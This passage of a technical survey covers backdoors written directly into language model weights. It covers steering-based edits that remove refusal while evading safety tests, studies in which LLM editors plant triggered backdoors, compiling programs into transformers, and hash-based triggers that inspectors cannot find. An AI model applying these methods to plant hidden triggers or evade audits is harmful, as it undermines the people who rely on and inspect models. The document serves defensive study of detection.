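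### Writing a change of attitude instead of a word

Later edits targeted chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. One approach linked the trigger to an agreeable opening word, in the hope that the rest of the answer would follow. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models edited this way often began by agreeing but then avoided the request, because the edit had changed the first few tokens and left the mechanisms behind refusal intact.

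SteerEdit, a method from Yin and colleagues, stores a different kind of value, a direction in the residual stream. The direction is defined by the average difference between a model's internal activations on requests it answers and on requests it refuses. Other researchers had already changed models' behaviour by adding such directions while a model was running, but this technique, called activation steering, requires control of the software around the model. SteerEdit instead writes the direction into MLP matrices, so that the trigger's key retrieves it and the backdoor is part of the weights. Yin and colleagues call this compiling, although it involves no program.

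To limit leakage, they require the update to have almost no effect on the keys from a sample of inputs without the trigger. Each row of the update must lie in the null space of those keys, so its dot product with each key is zero. The row (1, −0.5) protects (0.5, 1) in the same way, but here the vectors have thousands of dimensions.

Yin and colleagues tested the edit on three chat models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled on StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. The last column is each edited model's average score on three general benchmarks, as a percentage of the original model's.

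| Model | With trigger, before → after | Without trigger, before → after | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% → 60.0% | 0.3% → 1.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0% → 53.5% | 1.4% → 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9% → 45.7% | 4.9% → 6.3% | 97.2% |

When Yin and colleagues removed the null-space constraint, the edited Llama-3 fulfilled 65.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 63.7% without it, and its general performance fell to 61.2% of the original. Because the trigger made almost no difference, any ordinary safety test would have exposed the change. The backdoor's secrecy therefore comes mostly from the choice of row vector, which controls when the update acts.

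Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint protects only inputs that resemble the sample. It is also approximate, because they treat very small overlaps as zero. On another benchmark of harmful requests, the share that Llama-3 fulfilled without the trigger rose from 17.8% to 25.4%, a leak that does not show up in the StrongREJECT figures. Defenders can also filter the input for suspicious text. One such filter cut the success rate with the trigger from 53.5% to 14.5% and another cut it to 10.6%, both still well above the clean model's 1%.

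### Language models as editors

In ROME, BadEdit and SteerEdit, human researchers chose which layers to change and derived the formula. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab published a blog post claiming that a general-purpose language model could do such work itself, a practice they named weight-space programming. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarises their definition as a language model directly reading and writing another network's weights, guided by a description in ordinary language and without gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training).

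In the main reported example, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, wrote all 20,486 weights of a small network that played a version of the computer game Breakout. The network scored 517, while a trained network of the same design scored 25. Another reported edit changed 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in an existing language model, or 0.016%, and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

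Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute checked some of these claims in three days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Three new Breakout networks from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not copying a network it had seen in training. However, the trained network used for comparison was probably weak, since a well-tuned one in another study scored about 679, though the conditions may have differed.

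Astra did much worse when the task had no simple rule. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a handwritten-digit classifier without giving it any images, and its networks were about 50% accurate. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and ordinary training gives 97%. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes the networks that language models write as "programs in network form", which connects them to the much older practice of compiling whole programs into weights.

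Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis of the mathematics result, which found that the edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly but didn't improve its mathematics. They also report the criticism that every language-model experiment in the blog post let the editor use Python, and that some let it run the target model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit which raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. An editor that can test many changes can keep the best one without knowing why it works.

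*WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, limits trial and error for that reason. Its results suggest that language models can write small control networks from scratch but are not yet precise enough to repair or compress a large language model without serious side effects. A backdoor might be easier to write than a repair, because an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs rarely resemble, whereas a repair has to change how the model handles common inputs.

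### Editors that could not run the target

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested editing without feedback. The editor received a model's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor. It could inspect and change the weights, consult public reference material about the image classifiers, and look at the language model's vocabulary. It had no examples of the task and could not run the model or compute gradients. Wang and colleagues tested each edited model afterwards but never gave the editor the results.

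They used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three from Chinese companies, Kimi-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Tencent Hy4. The targets were three classifiers of very different sizes:

- a fully connected network with about 235,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, where a white square in the corner should produce the answer "0"
- ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights that recognises objects in small photographs, where a white square in the corner should produce "airplane"
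- Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 494 million weights that sorts news articles, where an ordinary English word at the end of the article should produce "Sports"

The table shows the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label and the accuracy on clean inputs. All five digit classifiers kept their original accuracy of 94.99%, so for them the table shows the number of changed weights instead of clean accuracy.

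| Editor | Digits: success | Digits: weights changed | Photographs: success | Photographs: clean accuracy | News: success | News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58% | 0 | 1.29% | 91.96% | 0.94% | 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 6 | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 913 | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 1,052 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
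| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 8,475 | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1,179 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

All five editors succeeded on the digit classifier, and Astra needed to change only six weights. The task probably made this easy. Handwritten digits almost never reach the corner of the image, so the pixels under the white square are nearly always black. Weights attached to black pixels have no effect, so an author can change them a lot while barely affecting how the model classifies ordinary digits, just as the input (0, 1) was unaffected in the two-dimensional example.

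Photographs are harder because white areas are common in them, and a convolutional filter is applied to the whole image, not just the corner. Four editors still reached 100%, but with very different side effects. DeepSeek's edit changed the fewest weights of the four (29,769) but did the most harm. It cut clean accuracy by more than 22 points and caused 24.4% of clean photographs of other things to be labelled "airplane". Astra's edit changed 83,407 weights, yet only 1.8% of those photographs were labelled "airplane", compared with 1.1% before the edit. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much an edit harms performance on clean photographs.

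Only Astra succeeded on the language model, where it changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%. Hy4 changed more than 11 million without producing the backdoor. Astra also planted the same backdoor in two other versions of the model, one with no training on the news task and one fine-tuned by a different method. The backdoor had a 100% success rate in both, and clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points in one and fell by 0.2 in the other. In all three versions, the model only had to choose among four labels, so the experiments don't show that an editor working without feedback could produce a long, specific payload.

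Wang and colleagues also examined how two of the editors approached the news task. In one record, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the model could recognise the trigger by its position, because the same template follows every article. This is plausible, but nobody verified that the edited weights worked that way. In a model that DeepSeek edited, projecting an altered internal vector onto the vocabulary favoured "Sports". As Wang and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that the model would give that answer for a complete article. The same caution applies to reading a payload off the weights by this method.

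Wang and colleagues assessed only models that an editor had returned and that loaded correctly, so the 100% figures exclude requests that didn't produce such a model. The researchers also lack complete records of repeated attempts. Their results show that Astra can produce all three backdoors, but not how often it would refuse, fail or return a broken model if someone asked again.

### An editor that could test its changes

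In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an inexpensive editor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, much more help. It received about 770 labelled reviews from one website and a written rule for the backdoor, and it could run the target model within a fixed budget. It had no training tools, no ready-made editing formula and no hint about which layer to change. The targets were three open language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. Liu and colleagues ran three sessions for each combination of target and website (IMDb film reviews or Yelp business reviews), 18 in total.

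The target models read a review and answer "Positive" or "Negative". The trigger was a section sign (§) immediately after the word "Sentiment:" at the end of the prompt. It was meant to change the model's answer to "Negative" for positive reviews and leave its answer unchanged for negative ones. The editor had to pass a check on 256 hidden reviews before submitting its work. Liu and colleagues then ended the session, loaded the edited weights into a fresh program and tested them on more than 4,000 other reviews from each website.

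On average, the trigger turned 99.2% of positive reviews negative on the website used for editing and 97.6% on the other one. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 in fees for the editor. The average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The largest average drop on any benchmark was 1.7 points, in grade-school mathematics, partly because some correct answers were in the wrong format.

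#### Near-trigger controls

A success rate near 100% doesn't prove that the backdoor responds only to its trigger. An edit that reacts to any section sign, or to any strange symbol in the right place, would score just as well. Liu and colleagues therefore tested each review under six conditions:

- no section sign
- a section sign inside the review
- two section signs together after "Sentiment:"
- a section sign and a full stop after "Sentiment:"
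- two section signs with a space between them after "Sentiment:"
- the exact trigger

The near-triggers correspond to the input (0.5, 1) because their activations overlap with the trigger's. The editor's early attempts leaked to them, as the formula predicts. Depending on the target model, its first edit worked on 67–90% of triggered positive reviews but also raised the error rate on the worst near-trigger by 25–55 percentage points. After an average of about four versions per session, the editor had cut that increase to under 4 points and raised the success rate.

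Testing the edits on reviews from the other website exposed more leakage. Edits developed on IMDb and tested on Yelp raised errors on the worst near-trigger by 0.7–4.7 points, depending on the target. Edits developed on Yelp, where reviews are shorter and more alike, raised them by 8.8–10.5 points when tested on IMDb. Yin and colleagues anticipated this problem. The backdoor's author can suppress leakage only on inputs like those in the sample, and a narrow sample leaves more inputs unprotected.

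#### Why average accuracy hid the side effects

An edit can make a model more likely to answer "Positive" or "Negative" even without the trigger. The model then gets more reviews of one kind wrong and more of the other kind right, and these changes can cancel out in its average accuracy.

This happened in the edited Llama models on clean website reviews that the editor had not seen. The error rate rose by 0.73 percentage points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 on negative ones. Each kind made up half of the test set, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, or about four reviews out of 4,100, although an average of 46.5 predictions had changed.

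Even separate error rates don't show the whole effect. The two changes are a net difference of roughly 15 positive and 11 negative reviews, or 26 in total, which is well below 46.5. The remaining changes must have cancelled out within each class, with the model getting some reviews newly wrong and others newly right. An auditor who has the original model can count every change by comparing the two models' answers review by review.

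#### Where the edits ended up

In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor settled on the last layer. Liu and colleagues explain that early layers process tokens almost in isolation, so a single section sign looks much like two with a space between them. By the last layer, attention has added the context. In one session, the editor measured a gap between the trigger and its near-triggers of 1.5 to 5 times in the first layer and 60 times in the last. The one edit in a middle layer needed a larger change to the weights and lowered its model's score on the mathematics test by 6 points.

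Li and colleagues had found almost the opposite in *BadEdit*, where editing the last five layers of GPT-2 XL worked notably less well than editing the middle layers. The trigger's position probably explains the difference. *BadEdit* put the trigger at a random place in the text and edited the response there, so later attention layers had to carry the effect to the point where the model answers. Liu and colleagues put the trigger at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so this step wasn't needed. An inspector therefore can't assume that a backdoor will be in any particular layer.

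The edits also varied greatly in size. In one of the 3-billion-weight models, a rank-one update changed about 22.5 million weights, nearly every entry in one matrix, but altered the matrix's overall size by only 0.54%. In one of the Llama models, the editor changed only the 6,144 weights of a single neuron, or 0.0005% of the model. These were two sets of input weights and one set of output weights, with 2,048 numbers each. This backdoor worked on 99.8% of positive IMDb reviews and all positive Yelp reviews, and raised errors on near-triggers by at most 0.05 points. The neuron's threshold may be why this edit leaked so much less than a typical matrix update.

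Liu and colleagues conclude that routine screening would miss such edits. Their results support this for general benchmarks and crude measures of the weights' overall size, but work on Zeng and colleagues' edits to dormant neurons shows that the conclusion does not extend to scanners that look for unusual neurons.

### How far the two studies can be compared

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed on the language model in Wang and colleagues' study but succeeded in every session of Liu and colleagues' study. The studies differed in much besides feedback, so feedback may not explain the different results.

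| | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Five | One |
| Targets | Two image classifiers and a 0.5-billion-weight language model | Three language models with 0.8–3 billion weights |
| Labelled examples | None | About 770 reviews |
| Running the target while editing | Not allowed | Allowed within a budget |
| Task | Give one chosen label out of four or ten | Turn "Positive" into "Negative" |
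| Near-trigger tests | None reported | Four kinds |
| Record of attempts | Returned models only | All 18 sessions |

The best evidence that feedback helps is in Liu and colleagues' study, where the same editor improved its leaky first attempts after testing them. Even those first attempts weren't made under conditions equivalent to Wang and colleagues' protocol, because the editor had already run the target and observed its activations. But feedback isn't always necessary, as Astra's success on all three of Wang and colleagues' targets shows.

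The side effects are also hard to compare. Astra's edited news classifier looks very selective, labelling 0.95% of clean articles from other categories as "Sports", but Wang and colleagues report no results for articles with the trigger word in the middle or a similar word at the end. They also report no test of whether the digit classifier behaves normally when white pixels appear elsewhere in the image, as its instructions required. Liu and colleagues' first edits still leaked substantially even though their success rate was already high.

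Only Liu and colleagues' study supports even a rough estimate of reliability. All 18 sessions ended with an edit that passed the hidden check, although one later raised near-trigger errors by 11 points on the larger test, above the limit of 10. If the sessions were independent, 18 successes out of 18 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 85%. That estimate applies only to one editor, one trigger and one simple task. To measure the effect of feedback, an experiment would need to have the same editor repeatedly attempt the same backdoor in the same model, with and without permission to run the model.

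## Can a whole program be compiled into a transformer?

The editors in those experiments had to work out which weights to change, or find them by trial and error. A compiler does this automatically by translating each step of a written program into attention heads and neurons, so the program's author knows in advance what every weight is for. Researchers have done this for small transformers built from scratch. Compiling a program into a finished language model is much harder, because the model already uses its whole residual stream and rescales it before every layer.

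### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes it as a human-readable way to specify a transformer's weights. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per token. A program starts with the tokens and their positions, numbered from 0, and derives new sequences from them.

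Elementwise operations process each position separately, as an MLP does. Adding 1 to the positions 0, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. Testing whether each token is "B" gives a sequence of ones and zeros.

A program moves information between positions with two operations, "select" and "aggregate", which together correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition. "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. For example, a position that selects two others with the values 10 and 20 receives 15.

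*TracrBench* (2024) gives sorting as an example of a familiar task that needs an unusual approach in RASP. The program sorts by counting rather than by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. For each token, one head counts how many others are smaller, which gives the token's place in the sorted list, and a second head then moves it there. For 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can still express complicated programs, including cryptographic functions on fixed-length inputs.

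Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, but they still set the weights by training. In one test, they trained a transformer on both the correct answers and the RASP program's attention patterns, and it reached 99.9% accuracy.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces the weights directly. The compiler first builds a graph of the dependencies between variables and lists the values each variable can take. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. It then translates each operation into an attention or MLP block, assigns the blocks to layers and assembles the weight matrices.

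Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. A variable such as the current token has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the matching dimension and 0 in the others. A numerical variable needs only one dimension. Another dimension always contains 1, and neurons use it as a bias.

A short program shows how the pieces fit together. It outputs 1 wherever the current token is B and the previous token is A:

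previous_is_A = aggregate(select(positions, positions − 1, =), tokens = A)

output = (tokens = B) and previous_is_A

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and every input begins with a start token followed by at most five other tokens. The residual stream then needs 13 dimensions: four for the token, six for the position, one for the constant 1, and two empty ones for the program's results. The hand translation below is a little more compact than Tracr's.

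The program needs one attention head that attends to the previous position. For the token at position i, the head gives position i − 1 a score of 100 and every other position a score of 0. Attention exponentiates the scores before turning them into shares, so each other position gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as much attention as position i − 1. The head then copies the value in the dimension for A at position i − 1 into the first empty dimension at position i.

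One neuron then computes the AND:

ReLU(current_is_B + previous_is_A − 1)

It writes the result into the last dimension. For the input A B B A C, the values are:

| Position | Token | Current is B | Previous is A | Sum − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

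The program takes ten nonzero numbers, apart from the codes for tokens and positions. Five determine which position the head looks at, one determines what it copies, and the other four are the neuron's three input weights and one output weight. If the last dimension also raised the logit of a chosen token, this harmless detector would be a backdoor with the two-token trigger "A B".

The start token matters because a head's attention shares always add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when the program selects no token. Tracr gives the start token half the score of a selected token. The start token therefore receives almost no attention when the program selects another token, and nearly all the attention when it selects none.

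An attention head can only average, but the start token also makes counting possible. To count w selected tokens, the head attends equally to those tokens and the start token, and reads 1 from the start token and 0 from the others. The average is 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP computes w from this.

### Why compiled models are small

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for counting, sorting and checking brackets. They don't expect anyone to compile a full language model this way, and Weiss and colleagues point out that nobody could write such a program in any language. Researchers mainly use compiled models to test interpretability tools, because they already know how these models work.

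Compiled models also look different from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled models' attention heads attend only to the selected tokens, and that the models often have more layers than they need and unusually wide residual streams for what they do. One of Lindner and colleagues' programs, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", uses 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input.

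Lindner and colleagues tried to compress these models by training a matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its internal values no longer matched the original's. It appeared to store each token's target position as a single number rather than using one dimension per position. So even training only this matrix, with all the other weights frozen, could make the written program an unreliable description of the model.

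### What changes in a pretrained model

The relevant case for backdoors is a small program inside a large trained model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes the difficulties of embedding such a program and proposes solutions. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and concerns arithmetic and logic, not backdoors.

#### Normalisation

Tracr's models have no normalisation, so a signal of 1 is still 1 when it reaches the next layer. Many current models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by the square root of its average squared entry. This multiplies every signal by the same factor, λ, which depends on everything else in the stream. Sah reports that λ can vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers.

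An AND neuron with a fixed bias of −1 can give the wrong output when its inputs are scaled by λ. If λ is 0.1 and both signals are present, 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 is negative, so the neuron doesn't fire. If λ is 3, a single signal gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the neuron fires when it shouldn't.

#### No bias terms

Many recent models have no biases in their MLPs. The author could use a constant signal instead, as Tracr does, but normalisation would rescale that signal too. The threshold would then move with the other signals, as it should, but the neuron's output would be λ instead of 1. These models also use gated MLPs, whose output shrinks at least as fast as λ² when λ becomes small. Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can give a clean yes or no at every scale.

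#### Rotary positions

The hand-made program reads each token's position from dimensions reserved for position. Many language models have no such dimensions and instead rotate the vectors that attention compares by angles that depend on position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. To look back exactly one token, an author has to combine many rotations into a score that is high at distance one and low at all other distances. With the settings of one of Sah's target models and only positive weights, the score at other distances was still at least 61% of its peak.

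#### A residual stream already in use

A trained model's residual stream has no empty directions, so anything a new program writes there disturbs something already in use. Some models also use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. In these models, changing a digit's vector also changes how likely the model is to output that digit.

### Letting training find the weights

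Training can get around these obstacles. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, compiled a program with Tracr and then trained GPT-2-large to imitate it. The training pursued three goals at once:

- giving correct answers to the task
- carrying the compiled program's internal values in the residual stream, in a form that a single matrix can read out
- keeping predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's

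This technique is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs or internal values. The program specifies the intermediate values the model should compute, but training determines which weights compute them. Unlike a compiler, distillation doesn't provide a known circuit or guarantee that the model works on every input within the program's limits.

Vergara-Browne and Soto tested three tasks: checking whether several kinds of brackets balance, adding whole numbers and counting the letter x. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model without the compiled program.

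| Test | Fine-tuning alone | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, ordinary test | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Brackets, three times as long | 88.6% | 98.5% |
| Addition, ordinary test | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Addition, four-digit sums | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| Counting, ordinary test | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Counting, three times as long | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The imitation clearly helped with brackets. Adding noise to the directions that carried the program's values hurt performance much more than adding noise to random directions, which is good evidence that the model used those values. But the model did worse on inputs unlike its training examples than it should have if it had really learned the programs for adding and counting. Some of these failures were expected, because the compiled programs themselves couldn't handle some of the harder tests. Even so, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't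 represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data.

### Compiling without training

Sah calculated the weights of an arithmetic circuit and placed the circuit in two open language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any gradient steps or worked examples. The circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies positive and negative whole numbers of up to six digits, though two numbers being multiplied can have at most seven digits in total. It starts when the model reaches the equals sign of a suitable problem and writes the answer. The model then continues generating text.

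#### Cancelling the unknown scale

Sah sends each signal x together with a reference signal r of known size. Normalisation multiplies both by the same λ, so their ratio stays the same:

λx / λr = x / r

MLPs don't divide, so a row of neurons approximates the division. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies a function of one signal by another signal. All the neurons in the row receive x and the reference r, but each has input weights about 1.7 times as large as those of the neuron before it. A neuron contributes almost nothing if r is too small for it, and its gate closes if r is too large. The outputs of the neurons between these extremes add up to about x/r.

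When λ changes, a different group of neighbouring neurons becomes active, but the total stays almost the same. A 250-fold change in λ moves the active group by about ten neurons. In exact arithmetic, the spacing between the neurons causes an error of less than one part in 100,000.

A yes/no test takes two layers. The first compares the signal with a multiple of the reference, which gives a clearly positive result if the signal is large enough and a result close to zero otherwise. The second divides that result by itself, which gives roughly 1 for a positive result of any size, while a result close to zero is too weak to activate the neurons.

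The same idea works between tokens. An attention head copies both the signal and its reference from the earlier token, so that token's λ also cancels. To make the head attend to a chosen distance, Sah combines rotations with positive and negative weights. The score is then 1 at that distance and at most −0.355 at every other distance up to 1,024 tokens. If the token at the chosen distance has nothing to copy, attention goes to positions that contribute zero, which serve the same purpose as Tracr's start token.

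Qwen needed a different solution because most of its layers use a recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention. Sah set these layers to erase their memory at every step and used their short built-in window to look back up to three tokens, repeating this to look back further.

#### Making room for the circuit

Sah widened the residual stream instead of looking for free space in it. Granite went from 2,560 to 3,700 dimensions and Qwen from 2,560 to 5,115. The circuit works in the new dimensions, which the original weights don't read.

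The two parts still affect each other through normalisation, which now averages over more entries. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the original normalisation weights by √(old width / new width). Without the correction, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on a set of test documents rose from 42 to 82 for Granite and from 30 to 276 for Qwen. The correction kept both almost unchanged.

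#### How accurate was the circuit?

The main test used 1,200 problems with numbers of one to six digits.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights in the circuit | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| Whole answer correct, original model | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Digits written by the circuit correct | 99.17% | 100% |
| Whole answer correct, with the circuit | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Perplexity, before → after | 14.30 → 14.30 | 9.47 → 9.47 |

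The 99.17% and 100% figures cover only the digits the circuit wrote. Sometimes the model then added another digit. For 10 + −8, Qwen's circuit correctly wrote 2, but the model continued with a 0, making the answer 20. This happened less often when the problem was part of a sentence. Granite's remaining circuit errors came from rounding in 16-bit arithmetic and disappeared when the circuit ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

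Sah planned the layout of the circuits in the table by hand. An automatic compiler produced smaller ones, with 1.07 million nonzero weights for Granite and 2.25 million for Qwen. In 16-bit arithmetic, these got 93.7% and 95.7% right on a different set of 300 problems, many of them in formats that are harder for the circuit. The best scores and the smallest sizes therefore come from different circuits.

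Sah also fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples, and they reached only 42.2% and 61.7%. These scores are probably too easy to beat, because fine-tuning made Qwen worse. The original Qwen scored 73.7% on the same test.

The models' other abilities changed little. On 4,392 questions in reasoning, science and medicine, average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 56.9% for Granite and from 66.1% to 66.4% for Qwen. Sah repeated the arithmetic tests on different hardware and got similar results, but nobody else appears to have replicated them.

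#### How often did it activate by mistake?

In the tests for false activations, Sah counted a failure whenever a circuit changed any token's logit by more than 0.5. There were no failures in 11,134 tests on either model. Of these tests, 10,534 were of the arithmetic circuit, with 5,000 using real text such as news, medical abstracts and code, and 5,534 using near misses such as dates, sums with decimals and numbers that were too long. The other 600 tested a separate circuit that evaluates logical formulas.

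Zero failures in 10,534 tests are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 3,500 on similar inputs. The result also partly reflects a rule Sah added to exclude problems with a dollar sign before only the first number, after an earlier version activated on all 50 of them.

The circuit has a better mechanism for staying inactive than the rank-one edits, which have no threshold. When there is no suitable problem, a large negative input pushes the gates so low that the computer rounds their output to exactly zero. Doing the same in a backdoor would limit leakage.

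### What an inspector could see

Sah warns that someone could use such methods to hide a backdoor that ordinary benchmarks and perplexity tests would miss. But Sah did not plant a backdoor or test a backdoor scanner, so the lessons for inspecting weights are inferences.

The clearest sign would be the model's width. An inspector can compare it with the width the original developer published, without running the model or understanding any of its weights. Granite normally has 2,560 dimensions, so a supposed copy with 3,700 can't be exact. The file also grows when the widened models are stored so that standard software can load them. Granite goes from 3.66 billion stored weights to 10.24 billion and Qwen from 4.21 billion to 13.18 billion, and nearly all the added weights are zero.

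Sah avoids most of this growth by storing the circuit separately, which takes only 15 to 28 megabytes. But that version needs its own software to run, so it would be of little use to an attacker who controls only the weights.

Hiding the circuit within the original width worked badly. Sah tried two ways of clearing space in Granite without retraining it. With one, only 1.67% of the arithmetic answers were correct, and perplexity rose from 14.3 to 44,801. With the other, 97.5% were correct, but perplexity still rose to 1,743, which would ruin the model for ordinary use and be obvious to anyone who tried it.

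These failures don't show that every compiled backdoor needs a wider model. The arithmetic circuit uses more than a thousand extra dimensions, but the detector for "A B" needed only two for its results. Zeng and colleagues' edit and the smallest of Liu and colleagues' backdoors fitted within the original width. Tracr-Injection doesn't widen the model either, though it requires training. Checking the model's dimensions could therefore catch a large circuit like Sah's but miss a small trigger detector.

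Sah suggests that an inspector who doesn't know the original width could search for groups of dimensions that barely interact with the rest, unusually sparse weights and very large negative gate weights. Sah didn't test whether these searches would produce false alarms on ordinary models. A crude disguise may not work, since rotating the widened residual stream by 30 degrees destroyed the two models' arithmetic and language ability, but more careful disguises remain possible.

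Comparing outputs with the original model could also help. Sah had both versions of each model continue 80 prompts for 48 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The continuations were identical for 50% of the prompts in Granite and 77.5% in Qwen. Small rounding differences can also change a continuation, so a mismatch would be a reason to inspect the weights but wouldn't prove that there is a backdoor.

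Compression might disable such a circuit even if no one was looking for it. When Sah stored the circuit's weights in 8-bit or 4-bit form, the smallest ones rounded to zero and the division failed. A backdoor that relied on the same row of neurons might stop working in compressed copies of a model, although a simpler one might survive.

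## Can a trigger be impossible to find even with the weights in hand?

An inspector who finds the compiled "A B" detector can read its trigger straight from the weights, because the detector compares the input with a stored pattern. A cryptographic check can instead store a value that is enough to confirm a correct input but not to find one. A model that uses such a check can have a backdoor whose trigger nobody can feasibly find without a secret key, even by studying every weight.

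### Checking a password without storing it

If a computer keeps its users' passwords in a list, anyone who steals the list has all of them. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) lists this kind of theft among the threats conventional cryptography couldn't handle.

The usual remedy is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. When a user chooses a password p, the computer stores only H(p), where H is the one-way function. At each login, it applies H to what the user types and compares the result with H(p). Lamport's *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* describes a login method built on such a function that stays secure even if an intruder can read all of the system's data.

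H is usually a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a fixed-length string. Changing one letter of the input changes about half the bits of the result, so a nearly correct password looks as wrong as a random one.

Diffie and Hellman call a task "infeasible" if it could be finished in principle but would take an impossibly large amount of computation, such as 10^100 instructions. The stolen value H(p) contains enough information to identify a password that works, since a thief with unlimited time could try every possibility. The password is protected only because that search would take too much computation.

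A model's weights can contain the same kind of check. The model computes H of part of the input, compares the result with a stored value, and switches on the payload if they match. An inspector can read the stored value and work out how H operates, but still has to find an input that matches.

Hong and colleagues' argument from computing time covered only the worst case. Hash functions fill that gap because cryptographers design them so that almost every randomly chosen secret is hard to recover. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so confidence in them rests on decades of failed attempts to break the best candidates.

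### The trigger has to be unpredictable

A hash protects a secret only if there are too many possibilities to try. The last column of the table assumes a billion guesses per second.

| Trigger | Possibilities | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 millionths of a second |
| One of a million common phrases | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 thousandths of a second |
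| Two words from a list of 100,000 | 10^10 | 5 × 10^9 | 5 seconds |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 5 × 10^21 years |

The strength of the hash function makes no difference in the first three rows, because the guesser never tries to invert it. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between guessing at a login page, where the site can limit the number of attempts, and guessing offline with stolen hashes. An inspector who has the weights can guess offline, with no limit on attempts. The inspector can also copy the check out of the model and run it alone, which is much faster than running the whole model.

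This restricts what an attacker can use as a trigger. Zeng and colleagues' examples, a repository name and a host name, are useful to an attacker because they turn up in ordinary work. But an inspector with a public list of a hundred million repository names could test them all in a tenth of a second at the rate above. A trigger that resists guessing has to be a long random string, which will never turn up by chance, so the attacker has to get it into the model's input every time. A cryptographic check therefore suits an attacker who can send text to the model, but not one who wants the backdoor to wait for a particular date or company name.

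### A puzzle network that computes a hash

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved a puzzle of this kind that the trading firm had published. Solvers received every weight of a network that output 0 for almost any text. The firm had designed the network so that nobody could find the right input by starting from a nonzero output and tracing gradients back to the input.

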